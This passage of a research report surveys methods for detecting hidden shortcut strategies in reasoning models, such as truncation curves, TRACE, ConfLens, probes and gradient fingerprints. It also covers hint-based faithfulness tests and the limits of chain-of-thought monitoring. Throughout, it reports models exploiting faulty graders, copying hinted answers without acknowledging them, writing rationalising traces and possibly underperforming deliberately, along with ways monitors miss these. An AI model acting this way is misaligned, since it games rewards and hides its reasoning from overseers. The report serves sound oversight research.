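| **Early commitment** | The model writes that the problem number is probably the answer and gives 265 | The model writes 14 × 23 = 322 and 322 − 57 = 265, but would have answered 265 before writing either line |
| **Late commitment** | The heading is "Problem 5 × 53", and the model writes that it will work out the number in the heading and use that | The model writes 14 × 23 = 322 and 322 − 57 = 265, and could not have answered 265 without these lines |

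A monitor can catch a shortcut by reading the trace if the model states it there. Wang, Joshi and colleagues found in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) that models are more likely to state shortcuts that take several steps. They put the answers to mathematics problems in the prompts and disguised some as calculations, for example by replacing 12 with 3 × 3 + 3. Models took longer to learn to exploit the disguised answers, but another model reading the traces caught this exploitation more easily because the models had to write out the calculation.

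Models state many of their shortcuts without being asked. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that 72 per cent of the exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit rationale. One model noticed that a checker tested only whether a report contained three decimal numbers, and wrote that it could generate plausible ones. A monitor that looked only for such statements would miss the other 28 per cent.

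A trace that mentions no shortcut may read the same whether or not the model needed the reasoning in it. In such cases, late commitment usually indicates a legible strategy, but not always. Wang, Joshi and colleagues also trained models with a faulty grader that accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. One model calculated 115,200 and then answered −115,200. It needed the calculation to produce that number, but any negative number would have earned the reward. Whether it committed early or late therefore depends on whether the researcher looks for the final answer or for any answer that would be rewarded.

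### Drawing a truncation curve

A truncation curve shows how the answer a model would give changes over the course of its trace. The researcher lets the model finish and records its answer, then cuts the trace at several lengths. After each cut, the researcher ends the reasoning and adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is" to make the model answer at once. Repeating this several times at each cut gives the share of forced answers that match the final one.

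Here are invented results for the hall problem, with five forced answers at each cut. One trace comes from a prompt with no heading and the other from the prompt headed "Problem 265".

| Share of trace kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heading | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| "Problem 265" | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The area under each curve is the sum of four strips. Each strip is 0.25 wide, and its height is the average of the values at its two ends:

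No heading: 0.25 × (0 + 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.9) = 0.375

"Problem 265": 0.25 × (0.9 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.975

If commitment means that at least four of the five forced answers match, the commitment point is three-quarters of the way through the first trace and at the start of the second.

The area is convenient for ranking traces, but it doesn't show the shape of the curve. A curve that climbs steadily from 0 to 1 has an area of 0.5, and so does one that stays at 0 until halfway and then jumps to 1. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that jumps are common. They cut traces from three open-weight models after every sentence and measured the model's confidence in the answer it was forced to give at each cut. In one model's solutions to competition mathematics, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

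They call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. To test whether the text before it mattered more, they changed a fifth of the numbers either before or after the boundary. The model kept its answer in 61 per cent of runs when they changed the earlier numbers and in 95 per cent when they changed the later ones. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. When they changed the later numbers, the model could still read its intact earlier working. When they changed the earlier numbers, they also removed all the text after the boundary, which might have helped the model recover.

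### TRACE: how soon the model can earn its reward

Wang, Joshi and colleagues introduced TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation, where AUC is the area under the curve) in October 2025. It plots the average reward for forced answers, whether or not they match the final answer. This lets it detect the minus-sign trick, because a model that has learned the trick gives negative numbers when interrupted early, and the faulty grader accepts them all.

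The researchers trained Qwen models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming tasks with deliberate loopholes. In mathematics, the prompt gave the correct answer as a problem number, or the grader accepted negative numbers. In programming, the prompt contained a solution, or the grader accepted any program that included the word "else". TRACE flags an answer if its area is larger than the average for the same model before this training.

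To find out which answers depended on a number in the prompt, researchers replaced the number with a wrong one. If the model then got the problem wrong, they labelled its earlier correct answer a shortcut. When the grader was faulty, they checked whether the answer would also pass a sound grader.

The F1 score for detection combines the share of flags that are right with the share of shortcuts that the method flags, and a perfect detector scores 1. For a small model that had learned to use the problem numbers, TRACE scored nearly 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the traces scored about 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the reader scored less than 0.1. The reader relied mostly on logical errors in the traces, and it found few in programming because those traces justified the copied solutions well. The 72-billion-parameter reader did not do much better than one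 with 14 billion parameters.

The near-perfect score in mathematics came from a fairly easy test. Many of the answers TRACE had to leave unflagged came from prompts with no answer in them, so it could do well by detecting whether the prompt contained an answer, not whether the model had used it. But when only about a quarter of the training problems contained an answer, TRACE still scored above 0.8.

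### Self-commitment latency

TRACE needs a grader, which an auditor may not have. *Self-Commitment Latency* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a method that doesn't need one. It compares each forced answer with the model's own final answer and records how far into the trace at least four of five forced answers first match it.

In one experiment, a small Qwen model attempted 50 GSM8K problems twice, once as written and once with "Hint: the answer is" followed by the correct number. Because the problems were the same, differences in difficulty could not explain the results. The median point at which the model committed to an answer was 73 per cent of the way through the ordinary traces and 3 per cent of the way through the hinted ones. In a randomly chosen pair, one trace of each kind, the model would commit later in the ordinary trace about 88 per cent of the time. This probability,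 counting ties as half, is called the AUROC, and it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect method.

On the 40 problems that the model solved in both conditions, the AUROC rose from 0.878 to 0.931. This comparison excludes wrong answers, which could have distorted the result because a failing model often keeps changing its answer until late in the trace. The useful signal was the delay before the model committed to an answer. Shen and colleagues had originally expected honest reasoning to show temporary retreats from the final answer, but a measure of such retreats scored only 0.520.

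The experiment distinguishes prompts with hints from prompts without them, which is easier than distinguishing strategies. Because the hint stayed in the prompt whenever the researchers forced an answer, an interrupted model could copy it even if it would have worked out the problem when left alone. This is plausible because the model solved 40 of the 50 problems without any hint. Shen and colleagues therefore treat early commitment as grounds for closer inspection rather than proof of cheating. They did not test how well a monitor could have done by reading the same traces.

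### Premature commitment

*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) introduces a faster method called ConfLens. It forces the model to begin an answer at each cut and counts the model as committed if its probabilities for the answer's first token have low entropy. ConfLens does not sample any answers, and it needs neither a grader nor the final answer.

They tested three kinds of shortcut. In the first, the prompt said that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain value. In the second, they trained the model on prompts that contained the answer without labeling it. In the third, they trained it with a biased grader, which accepted any multiple of 5 on math problems. The table gives F1 scores for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters.

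| Task and shortcut | GPT-4o reading the trace | TRACE | ConfLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, professor's hint | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics, unannounced answer | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mathematics, biased grader | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Code, professor's hint | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Code, unannounced answer | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Code, biased grader | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

ConfLens did about as well as TRACE in mathematics and better on most of the code tasks, and it was about 15 times faster. Both did much better than GPT-4o on the shortcuts the model had learned in training, but neither did much better than GPT-4o on the professor's hint in code. An untrained model may weigh such a hint against its own working, so it would commit to an answer less abruptly than a model trained to exploit an answer in the prompt.

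GPT-4o's scores are worse than they look, because a monitor that flags every answer has an F1 of 0.67 if half the answers in a test are shortcuts. However, Zhang and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the thresholds for TRACE and ConfLens, which gave those methods an advantage over a monitor that had only a prompt.

Zhang and colleagues also asked the model whether the answer it was heading for would pass the grader. On mathematics problems with the professor's hint, the AUROC was 0.283, so the model usually expressed less confidence when it was taking the shortcut. They suspect that the model was understating its confidence. It may instead have been less confident because its unfinished working gave less support to the hinted answer.

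### Probes as classifiers of single answers

Researchers can also train a probe to identify the strategy from the model's internal activations. This avoids interrupting the model each time, but someone has to label the probe's training examples.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) obtained labels by giving three open-weight models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. They call a model's reasoning "motivated" if the model switches to the hinted option, "aligned" if it chooses that option both times, and "resistant" if it keeps its original answer against the hint. They left out traces that mentioned the hint, so the remaining cases were hard for a monitor to classify.

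A probe applied before the model had written anything predicted motivated reasoning about as well as GPT-5-nano detected it from the full trace. A probe applied at the end of the trace did better than GPT-5-nano, though a stronger reader might have narrowed that gap. Still, the early probe shows that the model's activations contain evidence about how it will respond to a hint before there is any reasoning to monitor.

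Finding a hint in the activations does not show that the model used it. In two of the three models, a probe could identify the hinted option at the end of the trace more than 86 per cent of the time, even when the model had chosen something else. To test whether a decision found by a probe affects behaviour, researchers have to change the activations that encode it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues did this in *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) for decisions about whether to use an external tool. Pushing the activations toward the opposite decision reversed between 7 and 79 per cent of choices, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model often went on to justify the new choice in its trace.

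The design of the probe also matters. Boppana and colleagues found that ordinary linear probes applied to one token's activations could barely predict a model's final answer. Their successful probes weighted all the tokens in the trace so far, because the relevant information was not always in the latest one. Scalena and colleagues used similar probes to detect the commitment boundary without forcing an answer at every sentence. On competition mathematics, their probe for gpt-oss-20b signalled commitment within two sentences after the boundary in 92 per cent of traces. Their probe for a Gemma model did so in only 62 per cent and missed the boundary in 25 per cent.

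A probe can be accurate and still classify the wrong thing. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) points out that predicting whether an answer will be correct is different from detecting when the model has settled on it. *HACKTRACE* (2026) compares detectors of cheating in programming trained on two kinds of label. It scores them only on how well they rank different attempts at the same problem, so a detector cannot do well by recognising easy problems. With 294 training examples, a detector trained on whether the model had attempted a shortcut had an AUROC of 0.94, while one trained on outcomes had 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. The difference is probably because many attempts to cheat fail. Among programs that passed the tests, the scores were much closer, at 0.91 and 0.85, but that comparison covers only 17 problems.

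### Grouping repeated samples by method

Researchers can find the different strategies a model uses on a problem by sampling many traces and grouping them by approach. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) does this for 123 competition problems with 32 responses each. A language model describes the main idea of each response in a sentence or two, and the descriptions for each problem are then sorted into strategies. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sorted them similarly, with an average adjusted Rand index of 0.72, where 1 is identical grouping and 0 is chance. Both models sorted the same descriptions, so their agreement does not show that the descriptions were accurate.

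Grouping traces by the words they contain is simpler but can fail. *Learning How to Cube* (2026) describes an attempt to cluster 2,000 traces about how to split up logic problems. The best silhouette score, a measure of cluster separation, was 0.088, whereas clearly separated clusters usually score above 0.5. The clusters reflected recurring vocabulary, such as "positive" and "setting true", rather than distinct ways of reasoning.

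*Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model's internal activity shows which strategy it used. The experimenters cluster measurements of a model's activity taken while it solves 50 problems. They reword each problem without requesting a new method, and also request different methods for the same problem. If the clusters correspond to strategies, a new method should move the solution to a different cluster, but new wording should not.

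Grouping traces by their text can separate only the strategies that show in the text. Two traces that both calculate 322 − 57 would fall into the same group, even if one run needed the calculation and the other copied 265 from the heading. A researcher could instead draw a truncation curve for each attempt and see whether the model commits to an answer at the start of some attempts and near the end of others.

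Agreement between the final answers is much less informative. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, argue that a model that settles early on a wrong approach may repeat the same wrong answer in every sample. Taking a majority vote would then make the mistake look reliable. (They also use "commitment point" in a different sense, for the length of text from which a model's uncertainty best predicts failure across a benchmark.)

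### Recovering strategies without labels

Sometimes researchers can estimate a strategy mix without knowing which strategy produced any of the answers. They treat the scores as a mixture of two distributions:

f(x) = πs(x) + (1 − π)w(x).

Here x could be the area under a truncation curve, and f(x) is how often each area occurs. The share of shortcut answers is π, the distribution of areas for those answers is s, and the distribution for answers the model worked out in writing is w. The researcher observes only f and has to infer π, s and w.

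This is easy when the two distributions hardly overlap, as with the German children's solution times. Suppose the areas average 0.9 for shortcuts and 0.5 for worked answers, and that both distributions are bell-shaped and supply half the answers each. If each has a standard deviation of 0.1, the combined distribution has two clear peaks. If the standard deviation is 0.25, it has only one, because the averages must be more than two standard deviations apart to produce two peaks. The researcher can still fit a mixture, but the estimated share of shortcuts will depend heavily on the shapes assumed for s and w.

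A test that only flags an answer or passes it provides even less information. If it flags 17 per cent of answers, the model may have used shortcuts on exactly those answers, or it may have used none and the test may have a false-alarm rate of 17 per cent. The percentage flagged is the only observed number, and it depends on three unknowns: the share of answers produced by shortcuts, the test's sensitivity (the share of those answers it flags) and its false-alarm rate.

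Adding tests helps if their errors are independent among shortcut answers and among worked answers. With two tests, an answer can be flagged by both, only the first, only the second or neither. These four shares add up to one, so they give only three independent frequencies, but there are five unknowns: the share of shortcuts and two error rates for each test. Three tests give seven frequencies for seven unknowns, which is generally enough. Two tests are also generally enough if they are applied to two sets of questions with different shares of shortcuts and each test has the same error rates in both sets. Equal error rates are hard to achieve with truncation curves, which are likely to produce more false alarms on easy questions.

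Even a good statistical fit only sorts answers into unnamed groups, so someone still has to work out which strategy each group represents. Wang, Joshi and colleagues clustered answers by their TRACE scores and asked a language model to compare the two groups. The model correctly identified the problem number as the loophole, but it could not do so when a monitor's verdicts defined the groups.

In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) combine clustering with a few labels. For each trace, they calculate how a small set of added weights would have to change to make that trace more likely. They compress the result into a short list of numbers, the fingerprint, and sort the fingerprints into two clusters. A language model standing in for a human expert then labels 16 examples from each cluster. On programming tasks, the method had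 an F1 of about 0.8, compared with 0.6 for TRACE and 0.1 for a monitor reading the traces.

The method became less accurate once shortcuts made up more than 90 per cent of the answers, because the clustering procedure tends to form groups of similar size and so may put some shortcut answers with the few worked ones. If shortcuts are rare, it could instead put some worked answers with the shortcut ones.

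### Easy questions and long traces

Models also commit early on easy questions, where there may be no hint or loophole. Whether this counts as a false alarm depends on what the researcher wants to detect. If the model recalls that 25 + 75 is 100 and then writes out the addition, it has used a shortcut strategy, and early commitment is evidence of that. But it has not cheated, so a test for cheating should not flag the answer.

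Researchers can reduce this problem by matching difficulty. Shen and colleagues gave the model the same problem with and without a hint. If the model committed early both times, the pair counted as a tie and gave no evidence that the hint had mattered. Scalena and colleagues instead excluded traces for questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning. This makes it easier to study how written reasoning leads to an answer, but it removes many cases where a model recalls the answer and writes unnecessary working.

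Difficulty may also matter less than the choice of model. Scalena and colleagues found that the commitment boundary came 13 to 23 per cent of the way through one Gemma model's traces, depending on the benchmark, and 43 to 68 per cent of the way through gpt-oss-20b's. A threshold set on one model could therefore misclassify most of another's answers.

The share of the trace that comes before a model commits to an answer also depends on how much it writes afterwards. If a model finds its answer in four lines and stops after line 5, it commits 80 per cent of the way through. If it keeps checking until line 20, it commits 20 per cent of the way through, although it did the same work to find the answer. Wang, Joshi and colleagues warn that such overthinking could inflate TRACE scores, and suggest comparing the model before and after training on questions without loopholes. Counting the lines before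 commitment, as well as their share of the trace, would also help.

### Planted hints and forced answers

Nearly all the detection rates come from shortcuts that researchers planted, such as hints. A model can copy a hinted answer from the prompt, but it has to retrieve a recalled fact from its weights, so a method that detects copying may miss recall.

Researchers' criteria for labeling planted shortcuts also exclude many natural ones. In its mathematics tests, TRACE counts an answer as a shortcut only if the model fails when the hint is wrong, and Zhang and colleagues require the model to fail when they remove the hint. Such criteria may miss a shortcut when the model can solve the problem but copies the answer anyway. They may also miss it when a model recalls that 25 + 75 = 100, since the model could also have worked out the sum by carrying the 1.

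Some evidence comes from shortcuts that nobody planted. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) examines an open-weight model that settles on an answer because of superficial features of the question. The model often mentions the fact that should change its answer, but still gives the original one. Wang, Pham and colleagues tested their fingerprints on law-school logic questions, where a model can get the right option by guessing. The fingerprints had an F1 of about 0.8, compared with 0.6 for TRACE and 0.4 for the monitor. However, GPT-5 made the labels by judging whether the written reasoning was sound, so the test measures whether a detector can find bad reasoning behind a correct answer, but not whether it can find sound-looking reasoning that the model never needed.

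Forcing an answer can also change the strategy. Psychologists face a similar problem when they make people use a specified strategy. A model interrupted after one line has to recall, guess or compute the answer immediately, even if it would normally have used the next five lines to work it out. A correct forced answer therefore shows that the model could have answered without the rest of the trace, but it may still use the rest when it isn't interrupted. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that asking for an answer may make a model commit to one when it would otherwise have kept deliberating. Their probes do not interrupt the model, but they were trained on labels based on forced answers and may reproduce the same errors.

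### How often a flag is right

A detector's flags can be wrong more often than right even if the detector misjudges few answers of each kind. Suppose a model uses a shortcut for 100 of 1,000 answers and works out the other 900. A detector with a sensitivity of 80 per cent flags 80 of the shortcut answers. If its false-alarm rate is 10 per cent, it also flags 90 of the answers the model worked out. Of its 170 flags, 80 are right, or 47 per cent.

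The result depends strongly on how common shortcuts are. If the model used them for only 20 of the 1,000 answers, the same detector would flag 16 of those and 98 worked answers, so only 14 per cent of its flags would be correct. Published F1 scores also depend on how common shortcuts are in the test. This detector would score 0.84 if half the answers were shortcuts, but 0.59 if a tenth were.

A second test of equal quality makes flags much more reliable if its errors are independent of the first one's. With 100 shortcuts among 1,000 answers, both tests would flag 64 shortcuts and 9 worked answers, so 88 per cent of the joint flags would be right. However, requiring both tests to flag an answer would miss 36 shortcuts, compared with 20 for a single test.

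A second test adds less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose it has the same overall error rates but flags 90 per cent of the shortcuts that the first test caught and half of the first test's false alarms. Both tests would then flag 72 shortcuts and 45 worked answers, so only 62 per cent of the answers flagged by both would be shortcuts. A truncation curve and a probe trained on forced answers could easily share errors in this way, because an interruption that distorts the curve may also have affected the probe's training labels. Repeating the question with a misleading hint is less likely to produce the same errors, but an auditor can do that only after working out what the shortcut might be.

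## Why checks on a sample of reasoning traces can mislead

Testing the strategy behind every answer would take far more computation than producing the answers, so developers check a limited sample of inputs and average the results. The average can be accurate for those inputs and badly wrong for others.

### Planted hints

Many checks on reasoning traces count how often the traces mention a planted hint. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that an answer suggested by a supposed expert could change a model's answer without appearing in its chain of thought. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, the trace mentioned it 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

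In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) recounts these results and extends the test to twelve open-weight models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each kind of hint. Suppose a model chooses B without a hint, and the prompt then adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. If the model switches to D, another model judges whether it acknowledges in its trace that it relied on the professor's opinion. If the model stays with B or moves to C, Young leaves the run out of the score.

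The scores ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They also depended on the hint:

| What the hint said | Answers it changed | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor believed this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata listed this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
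| The automatic grader expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The average over all these cases is 69.7 per cent. The kinds of hint that models followed most often count most towards this average, which would fall to 63.3 per cent if all five kinds counted equally.

Faithfulness scores also depend on the judge. Young's second method, which searched for key phrases before consulting a panel of three models, gave an average of 82.6 per cent. For the professor's hint, it gave 97.3 per cent instead of 53.9. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent with Young's main judge, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had reported. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also failed to reproduce Chen and colleagues' R1 figure. With the older Claude 3 Opus as the judge, R1's score came close to it, but Claude Opus 4.8 rated the same transcripts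 as much more faithful.

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, had described hint tests as unworkable because recent models rarely followed the hints. Redwood found that all thirty models it tested still followed them. The models acknowledged correct hints less often than wrong ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. Some models may have solved the problem on a second attempt without using the hint. When Redwood dropped every question that a model sometimes got right without help, the gap shrank to 19 points but remained in all thirty models. Young's hints always pointed to a wrong answer, so those scores may overstate how often models acknowledge correct hints.

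Hint tests also leave out most cases of recall. If a prompt suggests that 25 + 75 is 110, a model will probably still answer 100, so the run will not count, whether or not the model needed its written addition. In Young's study, worded hints changed the answer in only about a third of runs. Redwood found that nearly all models followed wrong hints more often on harder questions, plausibly because they were less sure of their own answers. The scores therefore come mainly from questions where models are easily swayed.

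A low score also doesn't mean that the rest of the reasoning had no effect on the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It warns that searching for the hint's words can mislead, since a trace may contain them even if the hint had no influence.

### Questions with no hint

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting cues in the prompts. They tested models on 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether the Ajay River lies south of Salar de Arizaro and whether Salar de Arizaro lies south of the Ajay River. One answer must be yes and the other no, but Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no to both. Its reasoning for the first question was that the river is in the Northern Hemisphere and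 the salt flat is in the Southern. Its reasoning for the second was that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

The researchers sampled ten answers to each question. They counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49 per cent of pairs. The rate was 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 per cent (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget.

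These low rates cover only shortcuts that lead to contradictions. A model that recalls where both places are will answer both questions correctly, and the pair will pass even if the geographical reasoning it wrote had no effect on its answers. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore call their measure behavioural and treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They also acknowledge that reversing a question might change which facts the model recalls, although probes detected some of the bias before the reasoning began.

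*Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses natural prompts more broadly, changing details in them and observing whether the model's behaviour changes. It found traces that omitted important parts of a decision without giving a false reason for it. A hint test would miss these cases because it covers only one known cue and one expected effect.

### What system cards report

OpenAI now publishes results from a set of monitorability evaluations. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released part of the set in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes the three kinds of evaluation in the set. Intervention evaluations change the input and test whether a monitor can detect the change's influence from the trace. Process evaluations test whether the trace reveals the steps needed for a task. Outcome-property evaluations test whether a monitor can predict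 a feature of the response, such as cheating.

The main score multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor catches by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that gets 90 per cent of each right scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and one that flags everything scores zero. OpenAI reports results separately by task and amount of reasoning, which is more informative than a single average.

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic gives a much broader summary, calling the model's verbalised reasoning "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". Someone deciding whether to rely on traces for a particular job would need to know which behaviour the reasoning reflects, and on which inputs.

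### The argument against relying on the average

A model may have several strategies for a task, and features of the input influence which one it uses. Its reasoning trace does not show which strategy it used. If the tested inputs differ in those features from the inputs on which a failure would matter, the average rate of unfaithful reasoning in the test puts no useful limit on the rate for the inputs that matter.

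The evidence for mixed strategies and for the effect of difficulty is strong enough for this argument, whether a model switches between strategies or blends them. The weakest premise is that the trace does not show which strategy the model used, because models state many of their shortcuts in writing and a good monitor can infer others from gaps in the reasoning. Even if every trace revealed its strategy, an average measured on one set of inputs would be wrong for a different set, but a developer could notice the error by counting shortcuts in traces from actual use. The premise therefore has to hold only for important inputs that the test left out.

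Whether the tested inputs differ from those that matter depends on the test. Many tests, including those by Emmons and colleagues and Bürger and colleagues, deliberately use hard questions. These make it easier to show that the model used its written reasoning, but they are a poor sample of work that includes routine decisions.

### How the mix changes the average

A stratum is a group of inputs that are alike in the features that may decide which strategy the model uses. If stratum i makes up a share wᵢ of the inputs and has a rate rᵢ of unfaithful traces, the overall rate is

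r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ.

Suppose a model's reasoning traces are unfaithful on 2 per cent of hard inputs and 90 per cent of easy ones. If the developer tests mostly hard inputs while users mostly submit easy ones, the tests will underestimate how often users get unfaithful traces.

| | Hard inputs | Easy inputs | Overall rate of unfaithful traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 90% = 19.6% |
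| Actual use | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 90% = 72.4% |

The model is the same in both rows. A larger test with the same mix would only make the 19.6 per cent estimate more precise. Siegler's averages of children's solution times hid a mixture of strategies in the same way.

The overall rate of unfaithful traces limits the rate in each group of inputs, but only weakly when the group is small. Because no rate can be negative, a group's rate can be at most the overall rate divided by the group's share of the test. The easy inputs make up 20 per cent of the test, so an overall rate of 19.6 per cent allows a rate of up to 98 per cent on them (19.6 / 0.2). If a group makes up 0.5 per cent of the test, every trace in it could be unfaithful when the overall rate is only 0.5 per cent. If the test contains no inputs from a group, the overall rate sets no limit on that group's rate.

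The choice of tasks can greatly affect how much agreement a study finds between a model's text and its activations. Li, Yang and colleagues found that agreement for Qwen2.5-32B averaged 66 per cent over seven benchmarks, but it was 90 per cent on a harder version of MMLU and only 4 per cent on the planning task ProsQA. Without ProsQA, the average would have been 77 per cent, with no sign that agreement could be so low.

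### Rare inputs and repeated samples

Even a test drawn at random from actual use can miss a rare kind of input. Suppose a model that screens job applications always uses a shortcut when a CV mentions a certain employer, and such CVs make up 0.5 per cent of the test set. The chance that 300 random draws include none of them is

0.995³⁰⁰ = 22 per cent.

The developer would need to sample 598 traces for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one unfaithful trace. Even then, a single unfaithful trace would give a rate of 0.2 per cent and look like an isolated mistake, although the model used the shortcut every time it could.

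Sampling the same prompts repeatedly does little to solve this. If a model uses a shortcut on one attempt at 25 + 75, it will probably use it on the next attempt too. With n prompts, m samples of each and a correlation of ρ between samples of the same prompt, the equivalent number of independent observations is

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For 100 prompts sampled ten times each, with a correlation of 0.8, this gives 1,000 / 8.2, or about 122. If the test found a rate of 20 per cent, the correct margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, but treating all 1,000 traces as independent would give about 2.5. Sampling the same 100 prompts more times could never raise the equivalent number above 125. Redwood makes a similar point about its own data, in which one question asked with six hints gives six measurements but not six independent data points.

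Repeated samples are still needed to find out whether something influenced the answer to one prompt, which is why Bürger and colleagues drew up to 2,000 traces for each version of a case. The results of such a test are precise for the cases it includes, but they give no information about kinds of cases it leaves out.

Too few samples per prompt can also make a monitor look worse than it is. Guan and colleagues run each problem thirty times with an intervention and thirty times without. Even if the intervention has no effect, chance will make it appear to have one on nearly half the problems, and the monitor will seem to have missed it. This made monitorability appear to fall late in one of OpenAI's training runs, on a test of whether models deliberately underperform.

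Guan and colleagues now use 60 per cent of the runs to select problems with a clear effect and the rest to score the monitor. They report no score if the effect is positive on fewer than a tenth of the problems. This removes much of the noise, but it also excludes problems where a real influence is weak, so the published score covers only the stronger influences.

### Whether dangerous tasks need written reasoning

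Defenders of monitoring can reply that unfaithful traces on easy questions are harmless. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), which Bürger and colleagues discuss, Scott Emmons and others distinguish a chain of thought that a model needs to reach its answer from one that may rationalise an answer it already has. Emmons and his colleagues argue that the failures in earlier hint tests were rationalisations, and that a chain of thought becomes monitorable when the model needs it. If serious sabotage takes long planning, that planning should appear in the chain of thought.

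Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, turns this reply into a plan for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer first shows that the model cannot do the dangerous task without written reasoning, then that a monitor would catch the reasoning the task requires. The first part is difficult to test because a model told not to reason may still do so in its answer, which would make it seem more capable without a reasoning trace than it is. It may also underperform deliberately, which would make it seem less capable.

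The best evidence for the reply comes from METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). METR, which evaluates the capabilities of AI models, gave three models mathematics problems they could not solve unaided, with clues to the answers. Some clues took several steps to decipher, such as a note giving the answer as the length of a phrase plus 4,002. Among 21,272 traces where the model needed written reasoning to understand the clue, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned a clue.

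Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) found a much weaker effect in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*. They asked seven reasoning models to make everyday choices, such as which flight to book, and added a detail intended to change the choice. When the detail was a plain statement that one airline's parent company had withheld wages, a monitor detected the influence in 12 per cent of the changed choices. They then split the information into a chain of facts about the airline's owners and contractors, which a model had to piece together in writing. Detection rose, but only to 51 per cent.

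The two studies' results may differ because the answer depended more on the clue in METR's study. METR's models had no other way to get the right answer, so their calculations had to lead to it. A model choosing a flight, however, can trace the wage violations in writing and then justify its choice by the price. Duzan and Cooper Stickland also found that the required chain length varied by model. Six links were enough for most models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed fifteen because they could work through shorter chains without writing.

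A further experiment by Bürger and colleagues shows that information can influence a model's answer through reasoning the task requires, even if that reasoning never mentions it. They took traces that a model had written without knowing the patient's sex and found the point where it settled on a diagnosis. They then added the patient's sex to the prompt, kept the reasoning as it was and made the model answer. This changed the diagnosis only about 7 per cent as much as providing the information from the start. Most of the influence therefore seems to have occurred while the model was writing its reasoning, although the model almost never acknowledged it in the traces. Bürger and colleagues suggest that a trace will reveal an influence when the model needs many consecutive steps to process that influence, which is a stricter condition than needing a trace for the task.

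The reply is much less useful for decisions that are easy to make but have serious consequences. A model may be able to rate a job applicant or judge how urgently a patient needs care without long reasoning, so an improper influence on its judgment might not appear in the trace. One such judgment will not cause the kind of catastrophe Schulz is concerned with, but a biased model could make thousands of them. Schulz also requires a separate safety case for any route to catastrophe that involves no monitorable reasoning. An easy decision can be such a route if the model has enough authority, for instance if its approval alone would release a dangerous order.

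### Whether a trace has to be faithful to be useful

Another reply is that a monitor does not need a fully faithful trace. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that leaves out 2 × 2 = 4 while doing a long multiplication. A monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the working. Similarly, when an answer is easy to check, as with 25 + 75, it rarely matters whether the model recalled it or added the digits.

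METR tested this reply by having OpenAI's o3 judge whether a model had used a clue, given the problem, the trace and the answer but not the clue itself. o3 caught 99.3 per cent of the cases in which the model had used the clue, and correctly identified 96.2 per cent of the cases in which it hadn't. When the clue stated the answer, o3 still caught about 99 per cent of the cases in which it was used, even though the traces often didn't mention those clues.

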